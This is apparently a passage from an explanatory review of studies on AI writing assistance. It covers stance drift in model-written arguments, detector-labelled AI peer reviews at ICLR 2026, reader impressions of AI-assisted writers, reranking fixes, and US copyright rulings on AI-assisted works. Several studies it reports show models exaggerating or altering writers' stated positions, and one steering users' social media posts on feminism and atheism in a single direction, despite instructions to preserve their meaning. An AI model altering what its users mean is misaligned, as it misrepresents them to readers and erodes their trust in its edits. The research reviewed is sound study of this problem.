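The researchers write that models frequently changed writers' conclusions, but they base this on reading examples, from which we can't determine how often it happens. Students also had no chance to object to the revisions. The experiment shows what a model returns, but the model's influence on a finished essay also depends on whether the writer notices a change, such as "will be" becoming "likely", and restores the original wording.

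### Neutral essays about money and happiness

To see what people do with a model when they are free to object, the researchers paid 100 Americans $8 each to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 wrote without AI and 55 were given a chatbot. The researchers then divided the chatbot group by how people had used it. Some had asked for information or advice and written the essay themselves, while the heavy users had the model write much of it.

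GPT-4o classified each essay as yes, no or neutral. According to the researchers, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI.

That is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the starting point. The reported test statistic (*t* = 2.439, with 69 degrees of freedom) implies 26 heavy users. It also exactly matches counts of 18 neutral essays out of 45 without AI (40%) and 18 out of 26 with heavy use (69%). Those counts would make the relative increase 73%, so one of the published figures may be slightly off, but the difference is large either way.

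It's much less clear that the model caused it, because people decided for themselves how heavily to use the chatbot. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness have less to say, so they have more reason to have the chatbot write for them. A fairer comparison is between everyone who had the chatbot and everyone who didn't. If the 29 lighter users wrote neutral essays at the same 40% rate as the control group, about 54% of the whole chatbot group's essays would have been neutral. With groups this small, chance could easily produce that gap.

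The researchers also say that the neutral essays fail to convey what the users thought. But they asked the users beforehand about AI and writing, not about money, so there is no record of their earlier opinions to compare with the essays.

One heavy user's conversation shows how hard this is to judge. The user first asked for ideas, and the chatbot listed ten, including the point that money matters less for happiness once people have met their basic needs. The user then asked for an introduction with the thesis that people need money for basic needs but can't buy true happiness. The chatbot wrote one that the researchers describe as neutral and balanced. A record of contributions would credit the thesis to the user, who stated it in the request, but the user may have either already held that opinion or taken it from the chatbot's list.

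Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than did the control group, who wrote without AI, yet they were just as satisfied with them. People who had only asked the chatbot for information or advice resembled the control group in both their ratings and their essays. Again, they might have written that way with any tool. Still, the result fits the idea that it matters which steps of writing a person hands over.

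### Peer reviews at a conference

Paid volunteers may not care much about an essay on happiness, so for their third study the researchers looked at reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, who have a professional reputation to protect. They picked about 9,000 papers that had each received one review classed as human-written and one classed as AI-generated, and compared the two reviews.

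The paper's summary reports that the AI reviews scored a full point higher on average, but its detailed results give averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives almost the same averages for all the conference's reviews, so the smaller gap is very probably right. Reviewers had to choose 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so we would see a gap of 0.3 if 15% of the AI reviews came out one step higher than they otherwise would have.

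Nobody knows for certain which reviews a model wrote, and the labels come from a detector called EditLens. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how the company behind EditLens ran it on the whole conference and classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated. The detector put no ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, in that class, so the AI group probably contains very few reviews that people wrote unaided.

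EditLens separates edited reviews from generated ones less reliably, and it often classes edited human drafts as fully generated. Some reviewers in the AI group may therefore have read the paper, reached a verdict and had a model write up their notes. The researchers also acknowledge that the detector itself could introduce correlations, for example if warm praise looked more like AI writing.

They say the reviewers were forbidden to use AI, which overstates the rules. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it produced. Reviewers could get help with spelling and grammar, according to Emi, but having a model write the entire review could violate the code of ethics.

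Emi argues that the higher scores show reviewers letting a model judge the papers as well as write the reviews. If the model were only rephrasing reviewers' opinions, he reasons, AI and human reviews would have the same average score. This would follow if the same kinds of people wrote both, but comparing two reviews of one paper rules out only differences between papers, not between reviewers. Each reviewer had five papers to review in two weeks, according to Plagiarism Today. A reviewer who was short of time or unsure of the subject might have been more likely both to use a model and to give a cautious, middling score.

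An earlier analysis suggests that the gap is real, whatever its cause. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, using a different detector that estimates how much of a text's vocabulary is typical of a language model. It found 10,945 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and one human review. AI-assisted reviews rated the same paper 0.24 points higher than human reviews did if the paper showed little sign of AI, and 0.34 points higher if it showed more. The gap was about 0.4 to 0.5 points for weak papers, which another human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and it disappeared for good papers.

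Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4o alone review a sample of the 2025 papers. Its scores were 1.6 points higher than the human ones for papers with little sign of AI, and 2.2 points higher for the others. Nearly all of GPT-4o's scores fell between 6 and 7, however good or bad the paper was.

So most reviewers who used a model didn't simply copy its verdict. A gap of 0.24 is about what we would expect if 15% of them had adopted a score like GPT-4o's and the rest had scored as usual. The same gap could also appear if the model had slightly swayed everyone who used it, so we can't tell from scores alone whether a few reviewers delegated the decision.

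The reviews differed in content too. The researchers who compared the 2026 reviews had GPT-4o pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each one. These are some of the largest differences, as shares of all reviews:

| Point in the review | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Doubts about whether the results generalize | 11% | 18% |
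| Reproducibility as a strength | 2% | 4% |

A confusing paragraph probably gives a model less trouble than it gives a tired human reviewer, which might explain why AI reviews seldom include complaints about clarity. Losing those complaints could matter more to an author than 0.3 points, because a person who got lost on page four can tell the author, while a model may have had no difficulty there to report.

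### Passing a position through a model

Several of these results rely on a model to judge what a text argues. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this and how well they write a text that argues the position someone wants.

Liu and colleagues used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". A model received a proposition and a stance and wrote an argument of at most 100 words without naming the stance. A second copy of the same model, which saw only the proposition and the argument, then chose which of the five stances the argument expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each combination. The *stance preservation rate* is the average probability that the second copy chose the stance given to the first. Guessing would give 0.2, and perfect communication would give 1.

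None of the nine models they tested reached 0.7. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.686 and GPT-3.5 Turbo worst with 0.438, while the much newer GPT-5.4 managed only 0.593. The right-hand column below shows GPT-5.4 again after the most successful of the remedies:

| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | Recovered by default | Recovered after review and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96% |
| Agree | 15% | 72% |
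| Neutral | 70% | 61% |
| Disagree | 14% | 67% |
| Disagree strongly | 98% | 92% |

Nearly all the losses are in the middle of the scale, where "Agree" usually came back as "Agree strongly" and "Disagree" as "Disagree strongly". If we count only whether GPT-5.4 kept the position for, against or neutral, it succeeded 92% of the time, which is much less alarming than 59%. But the change in strength may still matter to some writers, such as a politician who only mildly supports a fuel tax.

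The test is hard. A person who mildly agrees with a proposition might also write 100 words that sound fairly committed, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any people. They point out that every model exaggerated moderate stances more often than it softened strong ones, so the errors didn't come only from a failure to distinguish the two. But asking for an argument may itself encourage a one-sided response.

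To find out whether the writing or the reading was at fault, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When GPT-5.4 had to agree mildly, the majority of readers judged all 20 of its arguments to be against abandoning AI. It had written the opposite of what it was asked for. When it had to disagree mildly, the readers recognized mild disagreement, and the model itself misread its arguments as strong disagreement. Individual readers matched the majority label 74% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 47%. (Each reader's own vote counted towards the majority, which helps the human figure a little.)

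This is a single proposition, and a language model might be an unusual advocate on it. But it is a reason to be careful with any study that uses a model to sort essays into "for", "against" and "neutral", including the one about money and happiness.

Most of the remedies Liu and colleagues tried hardly helped. With GPT-4o mini, they tried shuffling the answer options, giving examples and having the model name the stance before choosing a letter, and the rate stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 0.593 to 0.637 when they asked the model to check its work against the stance as an impartial reviewer would, and to 0.775 when they also let it reason at medium effort. The extra reasoning made it much better at moderate stances but worse at staying neutral.

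GPT-5.4's tendency to exaggerate seems to contradict the hedging that GPT-5-mini added to the essays on self-driving cars, though it fits other evidence that AI text can strike readers as more extreme. But the model in *Stance Drift* had only a label to work from, while a model revising an essay has the writer's own sentences. The results therefore apply most directly to a writer who types "write a letter mildly in favour of free buses" and sends whatever comes back.

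### Checking a revision for changed claims

A writer might ask a second model whether the first model's revision preserved her meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested whether such a check would catch *epistemic drift*, a change in the certainty, frequency or precision that a claim expresses. In one test passage, a mineral sample held "roughly 1.5 percent water". Changing "roughly" to "exactly" would make the claim false if the true value were 1.49 percent.

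Kaliutau planted one change of this kind in each of 80 passages and prepared two versions. In the first, everything else stayed the same. In the second, the model Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but had to leave the altered sentence untouched. Four models then compared each version with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. In a third round, they judged the reworded passages again with a short checklist, which told them to look for changes in certainty, frequency, scope and the like. Since every passage contained a planted change, every approval was a mistake:

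| Model doing the checking | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Rewording made every model more likely to wrongly approve the same altered sentence. Among passages with a usable answer in both rounds, wrong approvals rose by 23 to 60 percentage points, and no passage went from wrongly approved to rejected. Models sometimes noticed the change and still approved it. For example, when "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" became "We always mistake familiarity for understanding", DeepSeek rejected the change in the original passage. In the reworded passage, it noticed the change but called it "minor" and approved it.

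The checklist appears to solve most of the problem, but it may do so partly by making the models reject too much. Kaliutau's only test of a harmless edit was a passage with a new heading, which is far easier to approve than a full and faithful paraphrase. A review of 24 of the reworded passages found that 20 may have changed the meaning in other ways besides the planted word. A model that followed the checklist strictly could have rejected many of these passages without noticing that word. The rewording could also have changed how the planted sentence read, as when the next sentence supplied an exception to "always".

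These percentages measure how well models check a revision already known to be faulty, not how often a model introduces such a fault when someone asks it to polish a paragraph. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to sample real revisions and compare them with the originals.

Kaliutau's other suggestion is for the software to show the original wording next to the edited sentence where the exact claim matters, and let a person, rather than a model, decide. The letter writer would then see that her neighbour "cannot pay the fare" in one version and "won't pay the fare" in the other.

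## What readers infer about a writer who used AI

A revision can also change what readers think of the person who signed the text. If the letter about free buses says fares must go, but its writer only leans that way, the newspaper's readers will take her for a campaigner. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, measured such impressions in five studies with British adults. They preregistered all five, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

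### Two texts by the same writer

The main study ran in June and July 2025, with 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers. Each writer received three political propositions from a list of 100. One proposition on the list was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. Of the propositions that clearly matched the left or right of British politics, half matched each side.

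Suppose one of the propositions were that buses should be free. The writer first rated her agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning ambivalent. She then listed her main reasons in at least two bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

A model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote its own paragraph from only one of these three inputs. If it received her rating or her bullet points, it wrote a new paragraph of 100 to 150 words. If it received her paragraph, it "rewrote" or "improved" the text at the same length. Across the three propositions, each writer got all three models and all three kinds of input, paired at random.

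The writer then edited the model's paragraph until she felt it reflected her opinion. Finally, she chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone, or called it a tie.

Each reader saw ten paragraphs, without knowing who wrote them or that AI might be involved. They rated every paragraph on 29 attributes of the text and its writer, including clarity, confidence, knowledge, mood, income and education. On average, ten readers rated each paragraph.

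Every writer in this design supplied one text with AI and one without on the same proposition, whereas in many studies of AI use, writers choose whether to use it. Her views, schooling and income therefore can't explain a difference between her two texts. Her own paragraph is also a closer match than most comparison texts, because she wrote it for the same task on the same day.

The paragraph a writer produces without AI is an imperfect standard, because she may write awkwardly and a model might convey her view better. In that case, a gap between her paragraph and the AI-assisted one would be a correction rather than a distortion. Röttger and colleagues checked this by asking the writers to describe themselves on the same questions the readers answered, and found that AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate.

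### More extreme, more confident and better off

When AI had helped, readers rated the writers' opinions as more extreme by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8 points. They also thought the writers were less open to changing their minds.

A difference of 4.5 points would be hard to notice in a single letter. But a 4.5-point average could also mean that 45 writers in every 100 seemed 10 points more extreme and the rest seemed unchanged. If most of the letters a newspaper prints were written with AI help, even a small exaggeration in each could make the town look more divided than it is.

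Writers who used AI also came across as clearer, more knowledgeable, more positive and more likely to have a privileged background. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, the study of the essays on self-driving cars and on money and happiness, found wording that could create some of these impressions. When they asked models for a general revision, positive language rose by 37% to 54%. Essays by heavy AI users also relied more often on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone tended to use personal experience. Readers may well assume that a writer who cites statistics instead of personal experience is better educated.

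*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, that models strengthen language patterns associated with dominant groups and suppress others when they polish or rewrite texts. The texts varied 21% to 50% less in complexity afterward, although their core content survived. The research included people who had filled in a questionnaire about their personal traits. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), the researchers could infer those traits less accurately after a model had edited the writing. This fits the British readers' loss of accuracy and suggests that a model removes some clues to who the writer is and leaves clues that point to someone else.

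The amount of distortion depended on what the model received. Opinions were exaggerated most when the model worked from bullet points, by an average of 7.4 points in a later study that used only bullet points. The exaggeration was smaller, but still present, when the model only improved a full paragraph.

Bullet points did worse than a bare number, even though they contain much more information. A rating of 62 at least shows that the writer is only mildly in favour. A list of her main reasons leaves out her doubts, and "less traffic" and "cleaner air" don't show whether she would march for free buses or merely vote for them. The model probably has to infer how strongly she supports them, and its estimate is too high.

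### Why the writers let it through

Writers could correct the AI paragraphs, but they edited only 23% of them. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

Writers did not want some of the effects that AI had on how readers saw them. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers what kinds of change they would accept from an AI assistant, they were happiest about seeming clearer and more relevant, and least happy about seeming more extreme and less open to other views. About 69% objected to seeming more extreme, and 45% to seeming more moderate.

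One explanation is that the writers didn't care enough to edit, since their readers were strangers and nothing depended on the paragraph. Röttger and colleagues accept that people might check a text more carefully when their reputation or job is at stake. Another explanation is that a writer can't easily see the problem. She knows she only mildly supports free buses, so she may read "buses must be free" as a brisk way of saying that, but a stranger can judge her view only from the words.

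Writers may overlook the distortion, so a second study tested whether telling them about it would make them less likely to choose the AI text. None of the three notices it tested had that effect. The 669 writers did the same task as before, and most of them saw a pop-up notice before editing and again before choosing. One version mentioned the welcome effects (clarity and relevance), another mentioned the unwelcome ones (extremity and closed-mindedness), and a third mentioned all four.

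Like the failure of warnings about biased autocomplete, this result doesn't rule out a small benefit. With around 160 writers in each group making three choices each, the researchers could easily have missed a drop of five percentage points in preference for AI. They also didn't show the resulting paragraphs to readers, so they couldn't tell whether the few edits people made were better targeted. The notice described only what AI does on average, so writers had to work out whether and where the paragraph in front of them had the problem.

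### Choosing among several drafts

Röttger and colleagues then tried to fix the model's output instead, in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The model always worked from bullet points. Each writer used a different version of the assistant for each of three propositions: the ordinary one, one with a longer prompt, and one with a selection step.

The longer prompt added 113 words, with an explanation that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and an instruction not to distort the writer's stance. The effect on readers' impressions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), so the longer prompt may have helped slightly or not at all. But the model still had only the writer's bullet points, which gave her reasons but did not state how strong her opinion was. An obvious next step is to give the model her rating as well.

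The selection step, which Röttger and colleagues call *reranking*, estimates the missing strength using two *reward models*, programs trained to predict how people will rate something. They made both by further training GPT-4.1 on ratings from the main study. One predicts the stance readers will see in a finished paragraph. The other uses a writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would have seen in the paragraph she wrote herself.

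The assistant first produces ten candidate paragraphs. For each candidate, a program then calculates how much further it is from the middle of the scale than the writer's own text would be:

excess = |*p* − 50| − |*b* − 50|,

where *p* is the predicted stance of the candidate and *b* the predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph. It multiplies a positive excess by 0.688 and the size of a negative one by 0.448, and picks the candidate with the lowest result. The two weights reflect the shares of writers who objected to seeming more extreme and more moderate.

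Suppose the writer's bullet points about free buses give a predicted stance of 70, which is 20 points from the middle. With three invented candidates, the calculation looks like this:

| Gist of the candidate | Predicted stance | Excess | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses must be free at once | 85 | +15 | 10.3 |
| Buses should be free | 76 | +6 | 4.1 |
| Free buses deserve a trial | 62 | −8 | 3.6 |

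The program picks the trial, even though 76 is closer to 70 than 62 is, because the weights penalize understatement less than overstatement. The formula also doesn't check which side a candidate argues for. A candidate with a predicted stance of 30 would argue against free buses as firmly as the writer argues for them, yet its excess would be zero. This should seldom matter, since the model writes all the candidates from her own reasons, but a check on the direction would be easy to add.

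Reranking cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6%, but it is less dependable for an individual writer. In tests on new material, the predictions from bullet points missed readers' average ratings by an average of 9.3 points, more than the exaggeration they were supposed to correct. Some writers must therefore have received a paragraph matched to a view they didn't hold.

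Writers also liked the reranked paragraphs less, strictly preferring them to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary AI paragraphs. Reranking had reduced effects the writers wanted as well as the one they didn't. It shrank the boosts to their apparent confidence and to clarity by 27% each, and the boost to their apparent knowledge by 17%.

Röttger and colleagues argue that readers link these impressions. A writer who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Reranking reduced an attribute more when it was more closely related to extremity. If they are right, companies have little reason to build a more faithful assistant, because their customers would choose the less faithful one.

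That may be too pessimistic. The reranking assistant had to produce ten varied drafts as well as select one, whereas the ordinary version produced only one draft, and some of the ten may have been worse. Testing an assistant that picked one of the ten at random would show how much of the lost preference came from the drafts and how much from the selection. A sentence can also be clear without being extreme, as in "I think buses should probably be free, mainly because of the traffic," so a program could select drafts that are both clear and faithful to the writer's stance.

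### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether the distorted impressions affect what readers do. Both used paragraphs from the main study that a model had written from bullet points, paired with the same writers' own paragraphs. The researchers dropped pairs in which the writer strictly preferred her own paragraph, since she presumably would not have sent the model's. From the rest, they took the 200 pairs with the largest average difference across 20 attributes and the 200 with the smallest.

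In the first of these studies, 802 readers played a trust game. For each paragraph, a reader had 20p and could hand some of it to the author. Readers were told that the author would receive three times that amount and could choose how much to send back, so it paid to give more to someone trustworthy. (No author actually decided anything. The researchers returned one and a half times whatever the reader had given.)

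In the other study, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The table shows how much more the AI-assisted paragraphs achieved than the writers' own:

| Advantage of AI-assisted text | All pairs | Smallest differences | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to the author, out of 20p | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Shift in opinion, out of 100 points | 1.41 | None detected | 2.87 |

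AI-assisted writers gained trust and persuaded people more, and they gained most where the model had changed readers' impressions most. Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance itself.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. A pair could end up in the right-hand column because the writer's paragraph was muddled and the model's was clear, so readers might have trusted the model's more for its clarity rather than its stance. The difference also combines 20 attributes, so we can't tell from it whether a writer seems more extreme or better informed. Comparing ordinary and reranked paragraphs made from the same bullet points would be a better test, because it would hold the writer's skill constant.

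The extra trust also depends on readers not knowing about the AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who learned that AI had contributed to a text questioned the author's credibility and expertise. Some said the text had lost its warmth, even if they had found it compelling before. One lowered their evaluation after learning that AI had written 20% of it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies with nearly 4,000 people in the UK, who judged others more harshly for handing tasks to AI, especially love letters, apologies and wedding vows. These results are compatible with the trust game, because readers can think better of AI-assisted prose but worse of someone they know used AI. The bus campaigner might therefore lose her advantage if the newspaper printed a note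 under her letter saying she had used AI.

### More neutral or more extreme

Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes people seem more opinionated. The two results look like opposites, but the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues |
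|---|---|---|
| Measurement | GPT-4o sorted essays into yes, no and neutral | Readers rated how extreme the opinion seemed |
| What the model received | Whatever the user typed | The writer's rating, reasons or paragraph |
| Topic | Does money lead to happiness? | 100 British policy propositions |
| Writers | 100 Americans, about 26 of them heavy users | 1,501 British adults |
| Comparison | Different people, who chose how much to use AI | Two texts by the same person |

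As far as the measurements go, both results could be true of the same texts, because one is a count of neutral texts and the other is an average of extremity. For example, ten writers might each write a paragraph that sits 20 points from the middle of the scale. If a model moves three of the paragraphs to the exact middle and the other seven out to 35 points, the share of neutral texts rises from none to 30%. The average distance from the middle also rises, from 20 points to 24.5, the same size of increase that the British readers reported.

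The model's input is probably the more important difference. In the British study, the model always received something that showed which side the writer was on. A chatbot user can type "write an essay on whether money leads to happiness" without revealing an opinion. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested what models write in that situation, using 212 political issues and requests adapted from real conversations. GPT-4o mini, the model that the essay writers used, wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 69 issues and mostly took a side on 111. So when users leave out their opinion, the model can produce a neutral text, but on political issues it more often takes a side they didn't choose.

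When GPT-4o mini is given a position to argue, it hardly ever shifts to neutral. Liu and colleagues had models write arguments for assigned stances. In only about 1% of GPT-4o mini's results, a stance for or against came back as neutral. In about 25%, a moderate stance came back as a strong one, though the model may have misread some of its own arguments. The same model can therefore produce both patterns, depending on whether it is told what to argue.

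The topic and the AI product also matter. Many thoughtful people would answer "up to a point" unaided if asked whether money leads to happiness, but it is a less natural answer to whether the UK should make a vaccine compulsory. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's 2026 election. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models, and a model's leaning depended on the issue and the task.

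The results therefore don't contradict each other, but the British study deserves more weight because it has far more writers and compares each of them with herself. The neutral essays came from a small group who had chosen to rely on the chatbot. It is fairly safe to expect that a writer who gives a model her reasons will sound surer than she is, but much less certain how someone who asks an open question will sound.

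The hedged revisions of the self-driving car essays are harder to reconcile with the British results, because the model softened the conclusion even though it had the student's complete text. But the revisions were selected examples, while the British figures are averages. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the revisions, also wasn't one of the three models in the British study.

In a third pattern, a model can push all writers in the same direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, models were told to improve social media posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Gemma 3 12B made posts on feminism more supportive, whichever side the writer was on. Supporters' posts became more extreme and opponents' more moderate, so the average change in extremity across both groups could have been near zero. The same model made posts on atheism less supportive, although models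 tended to write favourably about atheism when asked for a statement of their own. A model's stated opinion is therefore a poor guide to how it will change the opinions in other people's posts.

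## Credit and authorship rules: prompts, copyright and journals

Suppose the letter writer has a chatbot write the whole letter. Her 150-word prompt tells the model to argue for free buses, open with the neighbour who skips clinic appointments because she cannot pay the fare, admit that the town would have to find the money, and close by inviting readers to Thursday's council meeting. The model writes a 250-word letter, and she sends it to the newspaper unchanged. She supplied the ideas but wrote none of the sentences. Whether that makes her the author depends on who is judging, because courts, journals and ordinary readers expect different things from an author.

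### What a prompt earns

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and distribute a work. It covers the way she expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may write another letter about a neighbour who can't afford the bus. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this distinction to AI and concludes that, with the technology then generally available, a prompt alone doesn't make someone the author of what the model produces, however detailed it is. On this view the letter writer has no copyright in her letter, though she may have one in the prompt if it is creative enough.

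The Office reasons from cases about commissioned work. In one, an organisation conceived a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, which an appeals court treated as mere ideas. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and reprint a collection of maps, and the court held that he was the author because the printer had carried out his instructions without changing the substance of what he had expressed. The legal question is therefore whether a model supplies the expression, as the sculptor did, or only carries out the user's instructions, as the printer did.

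To show that it is more like the sculptor, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and "highly detailed wood". The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the wood. Gemini chose the cat's breed, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

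The US Copyright Office holds that revising a prompt doesn't make the user the author of the output, because each attempt only produces another result by chance. Hard work doesn't either, because American copyright law doesn't reward it. Some commenters argued that a user becomes the author by recognising the right output and adopting it. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, hasn't painted it.

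Other commenters thought the Office was asking for too much control. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, also law professors, argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. Others pointed to Jackson Pollock, who didn't determine where every drop of paint would land. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours and layers and applied them with his own body movements, whereas a prompter chooses none of the corresponding details. The Office accepts some randomness as long as the person constrains it.

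That answer is persuasive for the cat but less so for the letter, because several of the arguments against prompts depend on turning words into pictures or music. Unlike the brushwork in a picture, the sentences of a letter can appear in the prompt itself. If the writer keeps adding her own phrasing to the prompt, it gradually becomes a draft, which the Office treats quite differently.

### Drafts, arrangement and editing

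The U.S. Copyright Office uses the term "expressive input" for a person's own work that they give to a model and that remains perceptible in the result. Its example is *Rose Enigma*, for which the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had an AI system make it photorealistic. The outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems are clearly visible in the final image. The Office registered Kashtanova's drawing as it appears in that image, but not the realistic lips or the shadows, which the AI system generated.

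The nearest equivalent in writing is a story told in the first person that a model converts to the third. Most of the author's expression survives, and she keeps her copyright in it. Sharma and colleagues imagined two peer reviewers, one whose review a model translated and one whose notes it expanded. The first would probably have the stronger claim under this rule, having supplied expression rather than mainly ideas, even if the second review was better.

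People can also add authorship after the model has finished. The table applies the Office's principles to the letter:

| What the writer does | What copyright can cover |
|---|---|
| Writes a detailed prompt | Perhaps the prompt, but not the letter |
| Tries 100 prompts and picks the best letter | Nothing more |
| Supplies a draft that remains recognisable | Her expression that survives in the letter |
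| Selects and arranges many AI passages creatively | The selection and arrangement, but not the passages |
| Rewrites the model's letter creatively | Her changes |
| Takes an argument from the model and writes the letter herself | The letter she wrote |

The fourth row comes from a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author wrote the text and used AI for the images. The Office registered the text and the author's arrangement of the text and images, but not the images themselves. It rarely accepts an arrangement of only two or three elements, so putting three AI paragraphs in a sensible order would probably not qualify for copyright.

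The last row covers the original letter, whose traffic argument came from autocomplete. Copyright treats its writer as the author, and the Office says that brainstorming with AI or having it outline a work shouldn't affect the status of what a person then writes. The law therefore fully protects a letter whose argument came from the model but doesn't protect one whose arguments all came from the writer. Copyright is meant to leave ideas free for everyone to use, so this isn't a mistake in the law, but it does make copyright a poor guide to who did the thinking.

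### Thaler and Allen

American courts have so far decided only the easier question of whether a work with no human author can be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine, and named the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human being to be the author "in the first instance".

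Thaler asked the Supreme Court to consider whether copyright could cover works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026). The Court turned the appeal down without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it, and the Court could still take up human authorship in another case. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* has little bearing on our letter writer, who claims that she, not the chatbot, is the author.

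Jason Allen's case is much closer to hers. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen had used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026). He then altered the image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

The government sets out its side of the dispute in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Office had accepted that Allen's alterations added creative authorship and offered to register them if he disclaimed the image from Midjourney, which was still plainly present in the finished picture. He refused and claimed the whole work, so the Office refused to register any of it. It argues that he could probably have had a certificate if he had agreed, and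 that it has by now registered thousands of works made with AI. (A year earlier its count was in the hundreds.)

On 25 August 2025, Allen asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the government responded on 16 January 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (7 July 2026) describes his request as still before the court. He argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard to his extensive use of Midjourney.

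A decision might settle less than either side wants. The judge has to interpret the Copyright Act independently but, as the U.S. Copyright Office stresses, must accept the Office's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Whether Allen's prompts controlled the picture is at least partly a question of fact, and it concerns an image generator as it worked in 2022. A court could uphold the refusal on that evidence, or because Allen wouldn't limit his claim, without deciding what copyright, if any, a novelist gets by giving a chatbot a 20-page outline.

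Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, but American owners need to register it before they can enforce it in court, and applicants have to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. If a model wrote half the chapters of a novel and the author only prompted it, the publisher might be unable to stop others from reprinting those chapters. Publishers therefore have a financial reason to ask how a book was written even if they don't object to AI, as with the two novels disputed in 2026.

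Other countries decide authorship differently, according to the survey in the U.S. Copyright Office report. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of an image he had made with Stable Diffusion, citing his choice of over 150 prompts and his later adjustments. Guidelines published in Japan in 2024 treat the number of attempts and the selection among outputs as relevant, but the U.S. Office discounts both. A British statute older than generative AI protects computer-generated works that have no human author and assigns authorship to the person who made the arrangements for them. The prompt-only letter could therefore have an author under British law but not under American law.

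### Measuring the prompt's share of the information

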